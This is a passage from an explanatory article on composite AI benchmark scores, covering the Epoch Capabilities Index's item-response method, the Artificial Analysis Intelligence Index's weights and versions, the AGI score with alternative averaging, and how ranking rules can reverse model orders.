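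Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, though, and even a strong general ability would leave some room for specialisation.

Krakauer's evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But when the first component weights all the tests about equally, removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about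 −0.25 even if no trade-off exists. The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative. Two benchmarks of hard mathematics and science still correlated positively (0.59), as did simple arithmetic and programming (0.53).

Comparisons of models trained in different ways give better evidence of trade-offs. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning and lower on next-word prediction. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. If a single general ability determined all scores, some wouldn't rise while others fell. But neither study was an experiment, and the models may also have differed in other ways.

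### What would tell the explanations apart

Epoch suggests testing models on a benchmark for an unusual skill that none of them saw in training, and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. They should if models have one underlying general ability (the "deep" world). The correlation would be weak if benchmark scores usually move together only because developers work on many skills at once (the "contingent" world), since no developer has worked on this one. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

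Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one, a visual puzzle, the model has to find the missing figure in a grid of patterns. Scores on the puzzle had a correlation of 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks, but with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The puzzle also depends on reading images, which many of the models did badly. The average over all three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks, which fits the deep world better.

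A training experiment would be a more direct test. A developer could train copies of one model on different subjects and test every copy on all of them. If a copy trained only on mathematics also improved at law and programming, this would show a link between the abilities that correlations can't establish. Epoch notes that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which suggests they don't expect general improvement to be enough. But they might buy such data even if it also improved performance in other fields.

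Whether one general ability explains models' benchmark scores affects how far anyone can trust a composite score for future systems. If it does, the model that leads today's benchmarks will probably also lead on tests that nobody has written yet. If developers are instead improving many abilities separately, that prediction holds only while they all keep working on the same range of skills. A company that stopped working on one skill could fall far behind on it while its composite score hardly changed.

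Kearns tested a modest version of this kind of prediction. He estimated abilities from 18 of his 19 tests, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relation between those abilities and the remaining test, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with model size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his factors. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. Scores on other tests therefore help a good deal in predicting a new one. But even within this single benchmark, all three methods were less accurate for the top 20% than for the models used to fit them.

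## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score for general ability, estimated from whichever benchmarks the model has been tested on. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They accept that one number can't cleanly capture what a model can do, but they assumed it could, to see whether the simplest version of the method would give useful results.

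### Comparing models that took different tests

A benchmark separates models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark typically saturates within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to full marks, so no single benchmark can cover the whole period since GPT-4. Averaging scores from several benchmarks can also mislead, because a model tested only on easy ones would look better than one tested on hard ones.

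Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory (IRT), which Epoch borrowed from educational testing, solves it by estimating the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together. The scores of students who sat both exams show how much harder one is than the other, so schools can also compare students who sat only one of them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the same logic for AI. A model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The method is also inexpensive because it reuses existing results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. A ranking limited to models with scores on every benchmark would have excluded most of them.

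### From capability to an expected score

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's ECI, and difficulty is on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability.

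Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above this difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)) is 0.72, so the model should score 72%.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
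|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of the curve, an extra ECI point raises the expected score by a quarter of the slope, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. Actual scores scatter around the expected ones, and before looking at the data Epoch assumes a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If it is 10 on both tests, an estimate of a model's capability from a single score has a standard deviation of 5 ECI points with WeirdML and 1.9 with ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper test, is therefore much better at separating two models of similar strength, as long as both are close to its difficulty.

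For stronger models, the advantage reverses. A model with an ECI of 170 should score 88% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, where it has almost no room to do better. Epoch assumes that scores scatter less near 0% and 100%, but this doesn't fully make up for the flatter curve. If p is the expected score, a single result gives capability with a standard deviation of roughly

2 × scatter / (slope × √(p × (1 − p)))

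At an ECI of 170, this is 7.6 points for WeirdML and 12.7 for ARC-AGI. More precise results have more influence on the estimate, so a benchmark's weight depends on the model being tested. If the two benchmarks have equal scatter, ARC-AGI has about seven times the weight of WeirdML for a model at 145, but WeirdML has nearly three times the weight of ARC-AGI for a model at 170.

### Fitting the scale

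Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once with a Bayesian fit. The fit starts with a wide range of possible values and calculates how probable each combination is, given the observed scores. It doesn't use a model's developer, release date or training computation. This gives a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch publishes the mean as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

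A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The formula above shows why Epoch needs this rule. Four scores near 50% on tests like WeirdML would give an estimate of a model's capability with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 points for four scores near 95%. The interval is therefore wider when few of the tests a model has taken are hard enough for it, even if it has taken many easy ones.

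Hard tests are running out for the best models. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page listed best scores of 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 97% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 94% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was lower, at 83%. If this continues, a new model could score so high that fewer than four of its scores are usable. The index can keep working as individual benchmarks saturate, but only as long as people keep writing harder ones.

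The formula also leaves the scale undetermined. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models have no interval because their scores are fixed, and every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

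### Which places at the top are secure

By mid-November 2026, the highest ECI was 173, and Epoch AI was tracking 240 models. Its table of 1 September lists the leaders on that date with their intervals. The last column below is based on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed and independent.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Probability that Claude Fable 5 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
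| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 98% |
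| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 | 99% |

The first four models are too close together to rank, because their scores are within 1.4 points of one another and each score's interval is about 6 points wide. Claude Fable 5 is probably better than the model in fifth place and very probably better than the one in eighth. Its interval slightly overlaps those of all nine other models, but two intervals can overlap a little even when there is good evidence that one model is better. The models from fifth to tenth place are also too close together to rank.

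Assuming that the models' errors are independent makes the ranking look less certain than it is. All ten models score above the upper anchor, so if Epoch has underestimated the distance between the two anchors, all ten scores are too high but their order is unchanged. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 71% to 78%, and the probability that it is better than GPT-5.6 Terra rises from 93% to 98%. Even then, the ranking of the top four remains uncertain.

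Comparisons over several years are much more reliable. GPT-4 scored 126 in the same table, and the top of its interval is 130, far below any of the leaders. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. It is uncertain when GPT-4's lead ended, because Claude 3 Opus passed it by only 0.3 points, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo that Epoch dates to January 2024 scored only 0.2 points below it. If that version had scored slightly higher, GPT-4 would still have led for ten months, about three times as long as o1.

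### Why scores change without a new test

In September, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 149.97, just behind GPT-5 Pro at 150.29. In Epoch AI's November listing, about a year after the two models were released, Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead, with 152 to GPT-5 Pro's 151.

A new result can change other models' scores by changing the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark with an estimated difficulty of 165, which suggests that the model's capability is also 165. If other strong models then do better than expected on the benchmark, Epoch might lower its estimated difficulty to 161, and the same 50% would suggest a capability of 161. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models had scored close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat.

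New results for either anchor can stretch or shrink the whole scale. In September, Fable 5 was 12.5 points above GPT-5. If a lower estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet widened the underlying gap between the anchors by 5%, this lead would shrink to 11.9 points, but the models' ranking would not change. The September intervals came from an older procedure, which refits the index to random resamples of the data, so a change of method might also explain some of the movement in the autumn.

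More results for a model usually narrow its interval. An earlier edition of the table, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave Gemini 3 Pro an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By September the interval had narrowed to 151.3 to 155.1. Some older models still have very wide intervals. Qwen3-Max, for example, had an ECI of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. A reader who saw only the score would not know that the data were also compatible with a model far stronger than GPT-5.

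### What a point is worth

An ECI of 150 means nothing by itself, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* says. The *FAQ* also claims that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that the scale is linear only because of the curve Epoch chose. On the logistic curve, increases in a benchmark score from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% all represent the same gain in capability. The cumulative normal curve has almost the same S-shape, but the third gain is only 80% as large as the first. Benchmark scores alone can hardly show which curve is right, and nobody has a separate measure of capability to check the curves against.

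The choice of curve matters little for rankings, because both curves put models in the same order on any one benchmark. It matters more for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. For other models, the rate was 6 points a year. A difference that large would probably remain if the curve changed modestly. But many new mathematics and programming benchmarks appeared in the same period, and reasoning models are particularly good at those, so the choice of tests could account for some of the acceleration.

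Epoch replies that comparisons between models are still meaningful, and that a linear index doesn't imply that everything people care about rises linearly with it. It also relates the index to a more concrete unit, the task length that METR's time-horizon benchmark measures. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. Ho and colleagues had fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models with a known time horizon and checked it on the rest. Their capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

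If these percentages are squared correlations, the formula for reversed pairs implies that the capability score puts 13% of model pairs in the wrong order for time horizon, while the median benchmark puts 21% in the wrong order. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps. However, the models were released over several years, so we can't conclude from this check that the index orders the current leaders correctly.

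### Inflated scores and missing tests

Developers can train a model specifically for the tests, and Epoch AI concedes that this makes the ECI overestimate some models. If a model has eight equally informative results and its developer raises one of them to the level expected from a model 10 points stronger, its ECI would rise by about 1.25 points, almost the gap between first and fourth place in September. Epoch AI has since added that open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to be tuned to benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between them and closed models.

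Companies can also publish only their best results. To counter this, Epoch runs many tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. This reduces the bias from selective reporting, but it does not correct for developers training their models for the same tests.

Epoch argues that highly specialised models should score low because the index is meant to measure broad ability. This is fair, but it assumes that the models have been tested outside their speciality. The method ignores missing results instead of counting them as zeros, so a mathematics model tested on only four mathematics benchmarks could get a very high general score. Two models tested on the same benchmarks are safer to compare, since one that dominates the other always gets the higher ECI.

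### Software and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics. Each version keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in its field. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, its mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

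Epoch puts all versions of the index on the scale of the general one. They can therefore show whether a model is unusually good at mathematics or programming compared with other models, but not whether AI is improving faster at one than at the other.

A model needs only two benchmarks in a field to get a score for it. To calculate the interval around that score, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample from the model's results in that field and re-estimates its capability. Suppose two equally informative benchmarks give estimates of 158 and 166. A quarter of the samples contain only the first benchmark and another quarter only the second, so the interval covers at least 158 to 166. If both benchmarks give 162, resampling adds no width, although two tests are still very little evidence. A narrow interval for a field is therefore convincing only if it is based on more than a few benchmarks.

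Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these versions to compare the scores of Anthropic's models in each field with their general scores. Most generations of Claude, including the recent ones, did better at software engineering than their general ECI implied. They did worse at mathematics, but the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, because the intervals around these two models' general scores alone are more than 3 points wide.

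Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern by comparing actual scores with those their formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch's component analysis of its benchmark data also separated Claude models from others, but all these results come from overlapping data, so they do not independently confirm one another.

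Claude models would tend to rise in the general ranking if Epoch added more software benchmarks to the index, and to fall or stay where they are if it added more mathematics benchmarks. The top four models in September were close enough that such a change could have altered which one ranked first.

### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index from one ability to four to put people on the same scale as AI models. A single ability can't do this because it requires one order of difficulty for both groups. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and badly on the puzzles.

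In the extended version, each benchmark draws on the four abilities to different degrees. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- fluid intelligence, which covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, which covers GPQA and FrontierMath
- agentic capabilities, which covers long tasks such as those in the Remote Labor Index
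- older question-answering tests, most of which strong models have saturated

By their estimates, the best models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On puzzles, the models were probably above the average person but below experts, and on long tasks they were roughly level with skilled generalists. A single score can't show this, because how a model compares with people depends on the ability being tested.

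The four abilities also predicted held-out scores much better than one ability did. But the data included the human results, which a single ability was bound to fit badly, so the improvement probably exaggerates how much the extra abilities help in comparing AI models with one another.

In this version, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, because each expected score depends on a weighted sum of the four. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit did not converge. That may have more to do with the shortage of data than with how abilities combine.

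Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and even the version with compensation gave different answers on different runs until the researchers added assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and they assumed that each new release in a model family was probably better than the last. Six of the ten final runs then agreed. The other four gave the same four abilities but placed some older models and the groups of people differently on long tasks. The profile of a new model with few test results therefore partly reflects the assumption that it improved on its predecessor.

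## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the AGI score

Two other well-known composite scores, unlike Epoch's, use weights chosen by hand. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine benchmarks, and the selection changes every few months. The AGI score, named after artificial general intelligence, averages scores for ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence.

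### Nine benchmarks in four categories

Artificial Analysis weights four categories equally in its Intelligence Index. The table compares version 5, from October 2026, with version 4.3, from September.

| Category in version 5 | Component | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% | 15% |
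| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on a command line | 66 | 10% | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research work on a command line | 70 | | 15% |
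| Science | CritPt (revised for 5) | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (revised for 5) | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | 15% |
| General | Humanity's Last Exam (revised for 5) | Hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Removed | GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | Office work, scientific code, long texts | | 25% | |

In the index, a strong score on one benchmark can offset a weak score on another, but several of the benchmarks grade individual tasks much more strictly. A model gets no credit for a GDP.pdf task unless its answer meets every criterion, and a single forbidden action in an AutomationBench workflow cancels the credit for everything the model did correctly in that workflow.

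AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no natural maximum. To fit it into the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Fable 5.2's deficit of 15 Elo points, described earlier, lowered its index score by only about 0.1 points.

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, 10% for correct answers and 5% for not making answers up. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for not making answers up and none of the 10 for correct answers.

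Some of the difference between two models' totals depends on which tasks the benchmarks include. The number of tasks gives a rough idea of how much. If each benchmark used a different set of similar tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's total would vary with a standard deviation of up to about 1.5 points, even leaving out AA-Briefcase. Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt contribute most to this variation because they have few tasks and heavy weights. Part of this error cancels when we compare two models, since they are tested on the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still well within the error.

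The choice of grader adds a smaller error. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of the benchmarks and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7.

### What a new version changes

New versions usually replace benchmarks that have become too easy. When version 4.0 came out in January, the top score fell from 73 to 50 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a*), although no model had become worse. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, but the order of models scored on both versions can still be compared.

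The relative ranking of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra changed across three versions of the index in under two months. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second on version 4.2. A few days later, the two models tied on version 4.3, as described earlier. GPT-6 Astra then led by eight points on version 5.

The September tie fairly clearly resulted from the changes in version 4.3, which replaced only two benchmarks, together worth 15% of the index, and changed how GDP.pdf delivers images. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher on the other new benchmark, AutomationBench-AA.

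The eight-point gap is harder to explain. In version 5, only 35% of the weight went to benchmarks unchanged since version 4.3, while 35% went to revised benchmarks and 30% to two new ones. Dropping SciCode hurt Fable 5.1, which had beaten GPT-6 Astra on it. Halving the weight of GDP.pdf probably helped Fable 5.1, which had trailed there with 26.2% to GPT-6 Astra's 33.2%. GPT-6 Astra led the revised Humanity's Last Exam by 64% to 60%, which is worth only 0.4 points on the index. The two new benchmarks could explain the whole change only if GPT-6 Astra's average lead on them was about 27 points larger than on the tests they displaced. It is more likely that several changes contributed.

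Version 5 also widened the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. For this gap, Artificial Analysis published enough component scores to show where the 12 points come from.

| Component | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, revised | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
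| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | At most 28% | At least 2.7 |
| CritPt, revised | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and the two new benchmarks alone account for more than half. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but that benchmark has a weight of only 10%.

Private questions can't be the main reason for the wider gap, because the gap is widest on Terminal-Bench-Science and the revised Humanity's Last Exam, which are both public, although Terminal-Bench-Science may be too new for anyone to have trained for it. Private questions could still explain part of the gap if developers of open-weight models train for public tests and do worse on private ones. Partly to stop this, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.

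### The same models on two indices

The ECI and the Intelligence Index use different scales, so readers can compare only the order of models. The table uses version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's table of 1 September, except those for the two newest models, which come from Lee's article.

| Model | ECI | Intelligence Index 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 53 |
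| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 42 |

The two indices agree on the order of 13 of the 15 pairs among the six models. The Intelligence Index has one pair tied, and the indices disagree on the order of Fable 5 and Opus 5. An earlier comparison also gives opposite orders. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 61.4 to 60.2 on the Intelligence Index in June, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), but Epoch's September table has GPT-5.5 ahead by one point.

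Both disagreements are too small to mean much. The models in each pair score within about a point of each other on both indices, and their ECI intervals overlap almost completely.

The indices also measure different things. Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings. Two of these, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, made up a quarter of version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. In early September, Opus 5 ranked second on AA-Briefcase, behind Fable 5.1 and ahead of Fable 5. That helped it on the Intelligence Index but could not affect its ECI. This may not fully explain the difference between the indices, because under the current conversion a one-point lead on the Intelligence Index would require a 133-point Elo lead.

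Epoch keeps easy benchmarks, while Artificial Analysis removes them. This makes the Intelligence Index depend more on recent kinds of task, such as long office projects, and a buyer may prefer that emphasis.

### How far the weights can move

Both leading models' science scores on version 5 are public, so readers can calculate how much weight science would need for GPT-6 Astra to overcome Opus 5.5's one-point lead.

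| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% |
| CritPt, revised | 61% | 72% |
| Science category | 59.8 | 66.6 |
| Whole index | 58 | 57 |

GPT-6 Astra leads by 6.8 points in science. To be one point ahead overall, Opus 5.5 must lead by an average of 3.6 points in the other three categories. If science has weight w and the others share the rest equally, the models tie when

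(1 − w) × 3.6 = w × 6.8

which gives w ≈ 0.35. Opus 5.5 therefore stays ahead of GPT-6 Astra as long as science counts for less than about 35%, compared with its current 25%. The published totals are rounded, so the true limit could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. GPT-6 Astra's CritPt score also comes from its high effort setting, while its total comes from the maximum setting, but a difference of a few points there would hardly change the result.

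The robustness test that Foster and colleagues used on the HDI can also be used for this calculation. Opus 5.5 leads by 1 point overall but trails by 6.8 in science, so moving 1 / 7.8, or 13%, of the weight to science produces a tie. Ireland's lead over Canada, one of the less secure in the HDI, takes a similar shift of 14% to erase. If the weight moved to CritPt alone, a shift of only 8% would produce a tie, raising CritPt's share from 10% to about 17.5%.

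Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55, depends less on the weights. GPT-6.1 Sol is 8 points better on CritPt and one point worse on Terminal-Bench-Science, and science would have to make up about 65% of the index for GPT-6.1 Sol to catch up. A reader who disagrees somewhat with the weights can still rank Opus 5.5 above GPT-6.1 Sol, but should treat the top two models as tied.

Removing a component is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In early November, Opus 5.5 led SemiAnalysis's GDPx with 12%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that GPT-6 Astra moves into first place if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. SemiAnalysis said that safety filters had lowered both models' scores in those fields. Those results belong in a score meant to show what a model would do for ordinary customers, because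 customers get the filters too, but they are misleading about what the model could do without filters.

Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for particular professions, with weights based on how often each kind of task comes up in the job. In finance and accounting, for example, long office tasks count for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. Setting these weights still takes judgment, but people can check them against the job. The general index has no similar outside reference for deciding whether science should count for 25% or 35%.

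### Ten abilities, a tenth each

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors proposed the AGI score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of factor analyses of human test results. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow skills below those.

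The AGI score measures ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, so a score of 100% would mean that a system performs at the level of a well-educated adult in all ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
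| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

The list of abilities comes from the theory, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights to reward breadth. In people, some broad abilities, such as reasoning, are much more closely tied to the general factor than others, such as speed. The choice of abilities also affects the score. Memory accounts for three of the ten, so a system that learns nothing from experience loses more points than it would if memory counted once.

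It is also uncertain whether abilities that describe differences between people are the right ones for AI. The factor studies of language models did not find the same groups of abilities as in people. This matters less if the aim is only to check whether an AI system can do what a person can, because any list of important human abilities would serve, whether or not they form separate factors in machines.

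### Averages that penalise gaps

GPT-5 scored 57% despite getting zero for storing long-term memories. Fares Fourati objected in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that an arithmetic mean lets excellent mathematics make up for a missing ability, while general intelligence should require adequate performance in all of them. The UNDP had dropped the arithmetic mean from the HDI for a similar reason in 2010. Instead of choosing another single mean, Fourati used the whole family of generalised means:

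M(p) = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. The table below applies the formula to the scores above, and its last column shows the results if GPT-5 had scored 1% of the maximum on memory storage instead of zero.

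| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1% on storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Fourati averaged the results over exponents from −1 to 1 and got about 24% for GPT-5, less than half its AGI score. If the zero is taken literally, the scores in the table give about 22%. Every exponent in the lower half of the range, from −1 to 0, then gives a result of zero, however good the model is at the other nine abilities.

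In the last column, improving from 0 to 1% on one ability, which might take a single correct answer, raises the geometric mean from 0 to 39% but the arithmetic mean by only a tenth of a point. This is a weakness of low exponents, because they make the score depend heavily on the zero point of the weakest ability's test, which is often chosen arbitrarily, as it was for Zimbabwe's income in the HDI.

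Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended looking at the profile of abilities. They did not claim that the abilities fully compensate for one another, but they described how developers use one to cover for another, for example by giving a model a very long text to work from because it can't remember earlier sessions. How much a strength can make up for a gap depends on the task. A long text may adequately replace memory when a model answers questions about one contract, but not when it has to learn a job over several months.

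The right exponent for averaging scores depends on the task. The lowest score is more informative than any average when a task needs every ability, while the arithmetic mean is reasonable when abilities can replace one another. The choice matters less when a model's scores are more even. Raschka, who publishes profiles based on the Intelligence Index, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Its arithmetic mean is 26.0 and its geometric mean is 23.7. A model with 25 in every category would rank below Mistral Large 4 by arithmetic mean and above it by geometric mean, but neither mean gives Mistral Large 4 a score close to zero, which would suggest no ability at all.

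## HELM and LMArena: how the rule for combining results changes the order

Arithmetic and geometric means combine scores, but some leaderboards use only the order in which each test ranks the models. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) did this on its early leaderboards, and LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers. Such leaderboards work like elections in which tests or users are the voters and models are the candidates, and they share the known problems of voting rules.

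### How two extra models can reverse an order

Suppose we remove Cedar from the earlier invented example, leaving Alder and Birch, and add two weaker models, Dogwood and Elm. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on each test, averaged over the tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Document work | Mean score | Mean win rate, two models | Mean win rate, four models |
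|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 84 | 70 | 74 | 76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Birch | 72 | 82 | 68 | 74 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Dogwood | 62 | 78 | 60 | 66.7 | | 0.33 |
| Elm | 58 | 75 | 64 | 65.7 | | 0.22 |

Alder has a higher mean win rate than Birch when only those two are listed. When Dogwood and Elm are added, Alder falls behind, with 0.67 to Birch's 0.78, although neither model's scores have changed. Dogwood and Elm both score between Birch and Alder in programming, so Alder is now last of four there. On the other two tests, Birch moves from last of two to second of four. The mean scores of Alder and Birch stay the same whichever other models are listed.

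### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining orders has some defect of this kind. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to benchmarks. With at least three models and at least two measures, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

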